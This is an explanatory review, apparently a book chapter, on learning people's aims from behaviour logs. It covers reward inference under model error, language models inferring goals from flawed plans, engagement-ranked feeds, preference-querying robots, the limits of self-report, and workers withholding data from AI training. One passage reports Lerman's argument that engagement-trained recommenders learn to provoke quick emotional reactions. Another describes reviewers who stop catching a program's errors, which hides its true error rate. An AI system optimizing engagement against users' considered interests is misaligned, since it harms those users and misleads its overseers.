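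In simulations, the person had a false idea of how the world worked or too strong a preference for immediate rewards. The error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the learner's model of the person was small. Ten people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position from their flights. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways.

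Hong and colleagues trained a clone on all ten people's flights and treated it as the true human policy. They built the engineer's model by mixing this clone with a near-perfect pilot in different proportions. The larger the clone's share, the more accurately the learner located the pad, with no sign that a small model error could cause a large mistake. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to find. The researchers could also improve the engineer's model by adding the policy it was meant to match, which an engineer studying the refunds clerk could not do.

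The two papers can both be right, even though their results differ, especially on discounting, because they allow different sets of aims. Hong and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the effect of an error in the discount factor is at most proportional to the error's size, while Skalse and Abate prove that any error can be serious. In the photograph example, many reward functions fit the engineer's assumption equally well, and Skalse and Abate consider the worst of them. Hong and colleagues assume that only one fits. In Lunar Lander, the learner could only move the pad, so it could not add 1,000 points in one place and take them away in another.

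Hong and colleagues also measure errors differently from Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues would count confusing a score of 0.01 with −0.01 as a small error because the numbers are close, but the two scores rank the options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier paper for this, and for assuming a unique reward function when most real problems don't have one. For the shop, a better behavioural model should help if the engineer has already reduced the clerk's aim to one unknown, such as the cost of losing an honest customer. It helps much less if the clerk's aim could be almost anything.

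### People read one another's aims all the time

People routinely tell mistakes from preferences, and often agree about which is which. If someone pushes a door marked "pull", for example, observers assume a mistake rather than a love of pushing doors. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond a liking for simple explanations.

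This suggests a practical reply to the theorem, which is that a language model could learn the shared assumptions from text. Novels, complaints and advice columns are full of people explaining what somebody wanted and where they went wrong. Those explanations would give the model good grounds to reject the idea that the clerk hates honest customers but keeps approving their claims by accident. The blurred photographs would be harder to interpret, because caution about fraud and a misread rule are both ordinary human reasons for refusing. Text also contains conflicting assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour.

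*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models interpret choices as people do. In one task, an observer sees someone choose one of several sets of objects and has to infer what that person likes. Across 47 such cases, GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97 when it was prompted to reason step by step. This is good evidence that a model can learn to interpret people's choices as other people do.

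But the shared assumptions may be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues also had models predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the highest average payout, while the correlation for people's choices was only 0.48. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people really did. Earlier research had found that people also expect others to be more rational than they really are. A learner that makes the same assumption will agree with human observers but, like them, will sometimes mistake an error for a preference.

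A model may also misapply what it reads about people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This only means that people prefer more money to less, but the models still favoured Tenits in their own choices. The models also weighed losses more heavily than gains after reading papers that described this as a bias. The experiments tested what the models chose, not what they thought people wanted, but the results cast doubt on whether a model that reads about a mistake will treat it as one. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

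In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested more directly whether a language model can infer goals from mistaken behaviour. They generated planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in which a simulated person had several goals but gave a robot only some of them. The person also believed two to four false things about the starting position, so their plan wouldn't work in reality. The model received the plan, the true starting position, the person's false version of it and the goals the robot already had, and had to name all the person's goals.

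The table gives results for the two models that finished most of the puzzles. A model got the hidden goals exactly right only if it named all of them and no others.

| Type of puzzle | Qwen3.5-27B: hidden goals found | Qwen3.5-27B: exactly right | Gemma-4-26B: hidden goals found | Gemma-4-26B: exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 44% | 27% | 33% | 18% |
| Childsnack | 52% | 25% | 49% | 24% |
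| Driverlog | 66% | 45% | 37% | 32% |
| Rovers | 75% | 56% | 48% | 29% |
| Satellite | 55% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The models could therefore recover part of what someone wanted from a plan based on false beliefs, but usually not all of it. The test was in one way easier than reading a real log, because the researchers told the models the person's false beliefs, which the refunds log doesn't contain. But the goals were arbitrary arrangements of things like blocks, which made the test harder, so knowing what people usually want was little help, and more than one set of goals could often explain the same plan. The models were also fairly small. The results support the claim that language models can allow for a mistake once they know about it, but the researchers didn't test whether a model can tell from behaviour alone that a mistake has happened. None of the models asked the person a question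 unless prompted, although asking greatly improved the answers for some types of puzzle.

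## Do clicks and other choices show what users want?

Companies that run social media feeds, news apps and video sites have to tell users' mistakes from their preferences for millions of people at once. Their *recommender systems*, which decide what each user sees first, learn mainly from logs of what people click, watch and share. For example, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking tweets by these predictions assumes that a user who reacts to a tweet wants more like it.

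Economists use the term *revealed preference* for what a person's choices imply they want. A *stated preference* is what the person says they want when asked. Someone who watches car crash videos every night but says in a survey that they would rather watch cookery videos has a revealed preference for the crash videos and a stated preference for the cookery ones. Either could be a poor guide to what the person wants.

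### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably reorders milk, and it sends samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to buy only a few small bags to avoid eating too many. The pantry's records show that the bags are always emptied, so it orders larger ones, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

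A pantry that predicts its owner's choices more accurately can leave the owner worse off. Suppose the owner eats fruit on 60% of the days it is offered and a large bag of Doritos on 95%. In a calm moment, the owner would score each portion of fruit as a gain of 2 points and each bag of Doritos as a loss of 1. A pantry that can't predict the difference offers each snack on half the days, so the owner gains an average of 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.125 points a day. A pantry that has learned both percentages exactly offers Doritos every day because the owner is more likely to eat them, and the owner loses an average of 0.95 points a day. More data on what the owner eats would further confirm the 95% but would not show how the owner scores each snack.

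Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an *inversion problem*. The designer wants to know about a mental state, such as a preference, but the data contain only behaviour. To infer the mental state from the behaviour, the designer needs a behavioural model. They compare this to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return to a submarine. To convert that time into a distance, the commander must know how fast sound travels in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salt.

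The model of the person is harder to check than the model of the water. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a preference as what someone would choose with more deliberation, and they accept that nobody can measure true preferences. Their definition is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann proved an engineer can't learn from behaviour alone. It is reasonable for the pantry, because many people regret what they eat on impulse and will say so.

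The owner's habit of buying small bags was a more deliberate choice than opening a bag in the evening. A log of the owner's shopping would have contained evidence of the wish to eat less. Once the pantry took over the shopping, the owner no longer made that choice, so a log could record only the eating.

### The tired radiologist

The same problem arises when a program copies an expert. To automate reading X-rays, engineers usually train a program to predict what a radiologist said about each image. The hospital wants the radiologist's best judgment, but radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. In 2023 Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no program that corrected for fatigue when automating medical judgments. As far as they knew, the data typically didn't include how long the doctor had been working.

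As with the brake light, testing the program on set-aside records won't reveal the problem. Training may average out many scattered mistakes, as it did with the pilots' lapses in the flight simulator, but the program will learn any mistake that radiologists regularly make on a particular kind of image.

Baseball umpires make regular mistakes of this kind. The rule book defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through, as a rectangle, but umpires call a shorter, wider oval. A program trained on their calls would learn the oval. An engineer can avoid this by using the rule book. Medicine rarely has an equivalent, and even a biopsy result is usually another expert's opinion. Sometimes the patient can supply the missing evidence. Programs for assessing knees usually learn from clinicians' judgments. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a study by Pierson and colleagues showing that clinicians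 are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. A program trained on patients' reports of pain would not copy that error.

### Do hurried choices produce a more biased ranking?

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a program learns more bias from people's quick choices than from their slow ones. In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of 42 and were promised a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a recommendation from a named stranger. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name that suggested a particular race or gender carried no information about the film. Some people had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

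People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, defined by race and gender. For people with more time, the difference was 1.4 points, with only weak evidence that it wasn't due to chance. The researchers then trained one program on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of people. The program trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the person's own group an average of 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the other program ranked them about one place higher.

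Ranking can turn a slight bias into a large one because it depends only on the order of the predictions, not on the gaps between them. Suppose a program predicts that people will choose 18.3% of the films from their own group and 17.8% of the others, and has no other information. If there are 21 films of each kind, the program ranks all 21 from the person's own group first. Their average position is 11, compared with 32 for the others, although the predictions differ by only half a percentage point.

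In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the programs again differed in the expected direction, by 3.3 places after hurried choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. But the men's own choices showed no statistically significant bias in either condition, and the estimated bias was slightly smaller for the men in a hurry. Agan and colleagues argue that a program can reveal a bias too small to detect in individual choices, because it averages over many of them. That can happen, but this experiment doesn't show that hurrying made the men more biased.

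The researchers also looked for the effect on Facebook by comparing News Feed, which ranked posts using people's quick reactions, with People You May Know, which suggested new friends. In a survey, users said they thought more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to react to.

In the US, 662 users shared their screens and rated the personal posts among the first 60 items in their feed, on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to". Among posts that users rated equally, News Feed placed those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. Among 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India, it placed equally rated posts from friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The researchers found no detectable bias in the friend suggestions in either country, though the Indian sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to 0.84 places.

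A shift of about one place in 60 is modest, and the two systems differed in more than how carefully people used them. The ratings also differed, because for friend suggestions the researchers asked how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted to see them. The film experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of hurry, and the Facebook audit shows only that a real system had the expected pattern. The paper dates from January 2023, so it describes Facebook as it was then.

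### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users directly about the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for them. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The tweets appeared in random order, and users weren't told which set each came from.

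| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User feels happy after reading | +0.12 |

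A standard deviation measures how much the answers typically vary, so a gain of 0.06 standard deviations is very small and a gain of 0.75 is large. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with its ranking than with a simple list of recent tweets. Judged by time spent, users clearly preferred the ranking, but when asked, they said it was barely better overall and worse for political tweets.

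Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all the reduction in hostility was in attacks on the user's own side. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. On Facebook, by contrast, users who were asked about individual posts didn't much favour friends of their own race or religion. Some favouritism may therefore be a reflex that people would disown, and some may be what they want even after thinking about it.

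One variant of the third feed broke ties between equally rated tweets by putting those without hostility to opponents first. This greatly reduced the hostility in the feed without showing users more tweets from their own side. The improvement came partly from an aim the researchers had added, not only from the users' ratings.

The audit covers a two-week period before Twitter became X in July 2023, so its findings are historical. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Each participant's third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which the ranking had already picked.

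### How closely do people read what they say they want?

More recent studies have also found a gap, but its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined logs from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. Users had listed the categories of news that interested them. For 77.22% of the 698 users with enough data, the category they clicked most was on their list. If each user had been given somebody else's list at random, 61.54% would still have matched, because many people list and read the same popular categories.

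Park also compared each user's whole list with the three categories they clicked most. The number of categories in both lists, divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.228. For example, a user who lists politics, business and health but clicks most on politics, sport and celebrity news scores 1/5, or 0.2.

This low figure doesn't show that users misreported their interests. A user who lists ten categories and clicks only three of them scores 0.3, even though every click matches the list. Many users also clicked very little, and the average rose to 0.300 among those with at least five clicks. Clicks also depend on the app's layout. About 65% of them came from headline sections, where a big story can attract people who have no lasting interest in the subject. When users went to a category page, the categories they clicked most tended to have larger weights in their stated profiles.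 Clicks also don't show whether users read the articles they opened.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but did not react to such posts significantly more often.

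Only four otherwise eligible people showed no gap, and the researchers excluded them because they wanted to interview people who had one. The final 20 participants therefore can't show how common the gap is. The test also made a gap likely, because it compared instinctive reactions under a time limit with a considered division of coins.

In the interviews, the 20 participants built a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Most favoured accuracy and balance, and their feeds resembled a popularity-ranked feed less than a random selection did. Four people's feeds resembled the popular one. Two of them decided to think like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but didn't know which news outlets were reliable and picked attention-grabbing posts by mistake. Someone can sincerely want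 accurate news without being able to recognise it, and their choices would then misrepresent what they want.

### Asking people while they scroll

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension of the same name that collects stated preferences as people make choices on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension offers to create a preference to avoid video games. If it can't determine whether a video fits an existing preference, it prompts the user. It then removes unwanted videos from the feed and inserts wanted ones. It also searches for, watches and likes suitable videos in a background tab to influence YouTube's recommendations, so YouTube's logs for these users include likes made by the extension.

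In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences. The Compass group refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. One person in the other group forgot the tool existed. Videos that matched what people had asked to see made up 49.3% of the Compass group's feeds and 20.3% of the other group's. The groups did not differ significantly on videos they had asked to avoid.

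A tool that inserts requested videos will naturally produce a feed with more of them, so how long people watched those videos is more informative. If their requests had only reflected how they would like to see themselves, they would probably have skipped the videos, which would then have taken up a smaller share of their viewing time than of their feed. Instead, the requested videos took up 58.7% of the Compass group's viewing time. This is only a hint that the requests were genuine, because there were few participants, most of them young and all recruited through a university. The Compass group also rated their time as better spent, but that difference could have been chance.

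### When choices are the better guide

People's statements can mislead as well. According to *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023), Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then watch something lighter. They may really want to watch the highbrow films but fail to follow through. But they may also add films because they like the idea of having seen them, and a service that showed only those films would bore many customers.

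Morewedge and colleagues don't recommend replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often can't explain what they like. Someone can know that one plate of nachos is better than another without knowing why. Choices can also reveal tastes that people didn't know they had, as when the pantry's owner enjoyed unfamiliar foods. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that an automatic response can be better than a considered one in familiar situations, where people have had plenty of practice.

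What users want also changes. One of the young adults in Kim and colleagues' study said that people might feel liberal on some days and not on others. A preference someone enters on a settings page in January may be out of date by March, while a log keeps recording what they do.

People may also give answers that make them look good. Agan and colleagues considered whether Facebook users had hidden a preference for friends of their own race. They didn't tell users that the study was about race, and none of the 50 users they asked had guessed it. They also argue that deliberate deception is unlikely, because to hide a bias, users would have had to keep a running count of their ratings for each group over 60 posts. But a user could be a little generous to each post from a friend of another race without counting.

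### What evidence would show which is closer?

Sometimes researchers know enough about a quirk of behaviour to correct for it. People click more on search results near the top of a page, even when better ones appear lower down. Researchers measured this by tracking people's eye movements. Search engines could then give less weight to clicks on results that were simply easy to see, without needing a full account of what each searcher wanted.

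For feeds, Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users to rate posts, then finding the kinds of posts that get more or fewer clicks than their ratings would predict. A platform could then adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. This assumes that the ratings are right when the two disagree. Alternatively, Agan and colleagues suggest comparing a quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as commenting. A large gap between the two would suggest that the quick one is unreliable for that kind of post. But slower behaviour may still be biased, since people also comment when they are furious.

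Repeated measurement is also a problem, because a platform's ranking affects the behaviour the platform later learns from. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that quick emotional reactions are the easiest to predict, so a system trained for accuracy learns to provoke them and then records more of them. The paper offers no new data for this, but cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people downloaded songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a song's quality was a poor guide to its success, and different songs became hits in groups that had started out the same, so the download counts partly reflected early luck.

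An experiment can break this loop by changing what people are used to and then letting them choose freely. In one that Morewedge and colleagues cite, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being, and afterwards used Facebook 22% less. This is good evidence that some of their earlier use was habit rather than something they wanted. But they went back to most of it once the payments stopped, which suggests that Facebook also gave them something they valued.

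A more direct test would give the same people a feed based on their clicks and a feed based on their answers, each for several weeks, in a random order and without saying which was which. They would then choose one to keep while looking at neither. If most people kept the feed based on their answers, and still used and liked it months later, that would be strong evidence that they hadn't just given the answers they thought they should. If they grew bored and switched back to the other feed without regret, their clicks would have been the better guide. The studies of Twitter and YouTube Shorts didn't run this test. The Twitter users rated single tweets, and nobody in the Compass trial tried both versions.

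## What can be added to a log to show what people meant?

The refunds log could not show whether the clerk was following the 30-day rule or trying to keep good customers. The shop could ask the clerk what they would do if a good customer requested a refund on day 33.

A question is useful when people with different aims would answer it differently. Researchers measure a question's usefulness by its *expected information gain*, the amount an answer should reduce the engineer's uncertainty. Suppose the engineer thinks the two aims are equally likely, and that a clerk gives the answer that fits their aim 90% of the time. A question about a regular customer who claims on time gains nothing, because a clerk with either aim would approve. The question about day 33 gains about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If the clerk says they would approve, the chance that they want to keep good customers rises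 from 50% to 90%. A second answer of the same kind raises it to about 99%, if the clerk's mistakes are independent.

If the clerk has misread the rule about photographs, the clerk's mistakes are not independent. The engineer could ask whether the shop should turn away an honest customer whose photograph is blurred, instead of asking about more blurred photographs. The clerk can answer this question without applying the misread rule because it is about an outcome.

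Asking a clerk to compare outcomes can also show whether they approve refunds to make customers happy or because they enjoy saying yes. The engineer could ask whether the clerk would rather approve a refund for a customer who leaves annoyed or refuse one for a customer who leaves delighted with a free repair kit. Without such a question, the shop could learn this only by changing its refunds, although the clerk may be tempted to give the answer that sounds nobler.

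### A robot that names what it is unsure of

In a real task, the engineer may not know which question to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for clues in the demonstrations. Their robot learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table. It should keep the cup upright, stay low, and keep away from a laptop and a person. Someone guiding the arm by hand can't easily attend to all four, and may hold the cup level every time but pass the laptop at varying distances.

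The paper adapts the Boltzmann model of behaviour by giving each feature of the task its own reliability. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + β₃θ₃φ₃ + β₄θ₄φ₄)

φ measures a feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop. θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how consistently their demonstrations showed that they care. The formula contains only the product of β and θ, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0) gives the same demonstrations as one who cares but was watching the coffee (β = 0).

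The method has five steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursue the feature while others ignore it. Without the comparison, the robot couldn't tell how much variation is normal for each feature.
3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains the variation. A language model first removes features that it thinks a typical person wouldn't care about, such as the distance to an apple.
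4. Tell the person which feature the robot is uncertain about, and ask for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.
5. Learn from both sets of demonstrations, relying on the new ones for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest.

The person replies by moving the arm again rather than in words. In simulations with one neglected feature, this method worked better than asking about features at random, whichever of the four features was neglected. With two neglected features, the advantage depended on which two they were.

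Twelve people then taught a real robot arm, which either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first performed the movement it had learned so far, or named the feature. Merker and colleagues scored the change in the robot's chosen movements on a scale where 1 is the whole range from the worst available movement to the best. The movements improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They got worse by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it first performed what it had learned.

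These are small changes, and the gain depended on step 5. The score fell by 0.017 when the researchers used the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature named but weighted them like any others. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature seems to have helped largely because the robot then had information about what the person would be attending to. Ordinary logs don't record attention, so even a rough record of it could be worth adding. People also had trouble identifying the problem themselves, and often worked on the wrong feature after watching the robot.

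The study didn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is telling whether a person neglected a feature they care about or is indifferent to it. The researchers told everyone to care about all four features and made sure the robot always named the right one. For features a person doesn't care about, the method relies on the language model's estimate of what a typical person would want, a normative assumption that doesn't come from the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

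### Choosing between two movements

Asking for more demonstrations means asking someone to do more of what they already found difficult. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two movements and asks which they prefer. The two movements might keep the cup equally level but pass the person at different distances.

The robot starts with what it learned from the demonstrations about the features people showed consistently. It treats the neglected features as unknown and assumes that irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then asks about the pair of movements with the largest expected information gain. The standard method also starts from the demonstrations, but it keeps any errors they introduced about the neglected features, so its first questions have to correct those errors.

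Across 20 simulated set-ups, the new starting point gave scores 13.0% higher than the standard method did after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a set-up where a robot carried a utensil and its teacher had neglected both how close it came to a person and whether it pointed at them.

The researchers also tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks under every condition. The new starting point and a one-sentence explanation naming the neglected feature both improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. People found the questions easier with the explanation but did not significantly prefer having it. As in the first study, the researchers supplied the correct feature and told people what to want, so the results show how well people can pass on an aim they were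 given, which may be easier than working out their own.

Directing people's attention to one feature can also obscure how they weigh it against others. In simulations with one neglected feature, scores first rose and then fell as the number of explained questions increased. If someone judges two movements only by their distance from a person, the answers don't show how much spilt coffee they would accept for a little more distance. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others. The refunds clerk could have the same difficulty. Questions about loyalty alone would show that the clerk favours loyal customers, but not how much the clerk would pay to keep one. To learn that, the engineer has to ask about claims where the customer's loyalty favours a refund but the cost counts against it.

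### What does it mean when nobody corrects the program?

A shop that already uses a program can collect corrections as part of the work. Like DAgger, this gives the program information about situations its own actions have produced. A correction also shows that somebody looked at a proposed action and rejected it, which a record of the clerk's own decisions never shows. But it doesn't show why they rejected it. If a supervisor changes a £60 approval to a refusal, the reason could be the price, the photograph or the customer's history.

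*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes using corrections to decide how much a program may do alone. The program starts by watching. After a person authorises it, it drafts work that somebody reviews in full, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone while a person handles exceptions. Each skill has its own level of autonomy, so the program might approve small refunds alone but only draft replies to angry customers.

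After the first drafts, the program can move up only if its correction rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, enough of the outputs must also pass. A person must then approve the promotion. The program moves down automatically if corrections become too frequent or the work becomes too unfamiliar.

Reviewers' corrections can mislead because reviewers may stop looking for errors. Suppose 10% of the program's decisions are wrong. A reviewer who catches every error corrects 10% of decisions, while a bored one who catches a fifth of them corrects only 2%. The program then seems to make a fifth as many errors, even though it hasn't changed. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to check how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the planted errors, a correction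 rate of 2% suggests a true error rate of about 10%.

The promotion rule is still a proposal. Weber and Taneja's pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each part, tested whether material from a professional's methods improved a program's answers. The average score rose from 0.717 with plain document search to 0.957 with the prepared material. Another language model gave these scores, and the results include no human ratings. The pilot did not change any program's autonomy, so it provides no evidence that a drop in corrections is a safe reason to give a program more authority.

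### Can people explain their own actions?

The obvious addition to a log is a box where the clerk types a reason. Its value depends on whether people know their reasons, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that they often don't.

Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to judge the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. They concluded that people explain their behaviour largely by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would.

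Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that the useful question is when people can report their reasons, not whether they ever can. The researchers in the stocking study discovered the effect of position by counting many shoppers' choices, so a shopper who saw one row of stockings once could not have detected it.

Ben Newell and David Shanks objected more specifically, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair that seemed no worse than the one before. These shoppers would have been comparing quality, as they said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order. Their explanation, "I chose the best quality", would then be incomplete but not false.

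Other evidence supports Nisbett and Wilson. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap, and some justified their choice with details found only in the face they had rejected.

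How accurately people report their thinking seems to depend heavily on when they are asked. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking as they work. Explaining afterwards why they did something is less reliable because it requires memory and inference. A clerk who mutters "the courier said it arrived intact" while refusing a claim gives better evidence than one who fills in a form at the end of the week. But talking takes time, and having to justify each step can change how a person does the task.

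These findings are mainly about how people explain past actions, which is different from stating an aim or judging a proposal. A shopper who is wrong about why they picked the last pair of stockings can still know that they want stockings that don't tear. Someone judging a proposal can look at what is on offer and doesn't need to reconstruct a cause. Merker and colleagues' robots ask for demonstrations and choices, so they largely avoid the mistaken explanations that Nisbett and Wilson found. In the tutoring study too, experts' replies were a better source of advice than interviews with them.

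Both stated aims and judgments can be wrong. People sometimes said they wanted more high-minded news feeds than the ones they enjoyed, and a person comparing two movements could favour one because it was on the right. An engineer can deal with this bias by showing some pairs again with the sides swapped. The shop could also test the reasons the clerk types. If the clerk gives a blurred photograph as the reason for a decision, the engineer can show the same claim with a clear photograph and see whether the decision changes.

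### Keeping track of how sure the writer was

Some workers already write down their thoughts as they work. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns scientists' laboratory notes into instructions for AI agents. In a single passage, a scientist may record that a reading fell sharply, question whether it is reliable, and suggest using a fresh solution next time. An agent that treats all of these as orders could throw away good data because of a passing doubt. Liu and colleagues call this error *uncertainty laundering*. In the opposite error, *directive loss*, the agent treats a firm instruction to discard invalid data as an opinion.

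The method labels each relevant statement as a fact, a judgment or a suggestion. "Fact" means only that the scientist stated it without hedging, so it can still be wrong. An agent may take strong action on a fact. By default, it keeps data for review when a judgment is doubtful and treats a suggestion as optional. Each instruction keeps its label and a link to the original note.

The researchers tested the labelling on 461 pieces of text from informal notebooks, open research notes and formal protocols. The best system scored 0.737 out of 1 at finding statements that should affect later work, on a measure that penalises both missed statements and false alarms, so it still made many errors. In a separate check, a second program, which follows fixed rules, copied all 149 instructions with their labels intact. This shows that the program preserves labels, but it doesn't test whether the labels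 are right.

In a further test on instrument data from three laboratory sessions, Notes2Skills was the only one of seven set-ups to avoid both kinds of error. Three sessions are too few to tell how often it would fail elsewhere. But the idea would transfer easily to the refunds desk, where "refuse, courier confirmed delivery" and "refuse, something odd about the photo?" should not count equally. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the method recovers expertise the scientist never wrote down.

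### Will people provide what the log lacks?

All these additions need the cooperation of people who may expect the result to replace them. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers and found that 59% had useful information outside their employer's records in personal emails or chats, and 60% had some in the histories of their personal AI accounts.

Half the workers, chosen at random, watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of people's work. The rest watched a similar video that didn't mention this. The explanation raised an index of unwillingness to share by 35%. The index covered recorded demonstrations, written documentation, extra monitoring, and work-related material in private messages and AI histories. Workers who saw the explanation were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that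 difference could have been due to chance.

These answers describe what people said they would do. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, a later version of the paper reports a study of 971 people who took surveys on the website Prolific. Researchers offered each person a $10 bonus for permission to use their past survey answers. Of those who had watched a video about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of those who had watched the other video. This is stronger evidence because those who refused gave up $10, though survey answers are not the same as the skills of a main job.

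Cullen and colleagues use a simple model to explain why holding back can be rational. A worker's future wage is

γ × (θ − α)

where θ is the value of what the worker can produce, α is the value of what the firm's AI can produce without them, and γ is the worker's share of the difference. If α exceeds θ, the wage is zero. Suppose the clerk produces £100 of value a day and gets half the difference. Without AI, the wage is £50. If a program trained on the clerk's full log can produce £60 of value, the wage falls to £20. If the clerk hides enough to hold the program at £20, the wage is £40. Hiding things takes effort and makes today's work worse, but the clerk may think an extra £20 a day is worth it.

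People are unlikely to withhold this kind of information at random, because they have the most reason to hide what makes them hard to replace. Suppose the clerk bases 80 refusals on the written rule and 20 on a private trick for spotting fraud, such as ringing a friend at the courier company. If the clerk records the true reason for 90% of the first group but only 30% of the second, the log contains 72 explanations that mention the rule and 6 that mention the trick. The trick then makes up about 8% of the recorded reasons instead of 20%, and a longer log would have the same bias.

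The missing explanations also distort how an engineer reads the actions. If the clerk moved the calls to a private phone and typed "outside policy" on every refusal, the log would omit the calls, and the typed reasons would seem to confirm that the clerk simply follows rules. If the clerk also worked slowly to seem harder to copy, an engineer using inverse reinforcement learning could mistake the slowness for care. A deliberately vague reason can look like the honest mistakes that Nisbett and Wilson described. Asking the clerk sooner might reduce the honest mistakes, but it gives someone with something to hide no reason to be more open.

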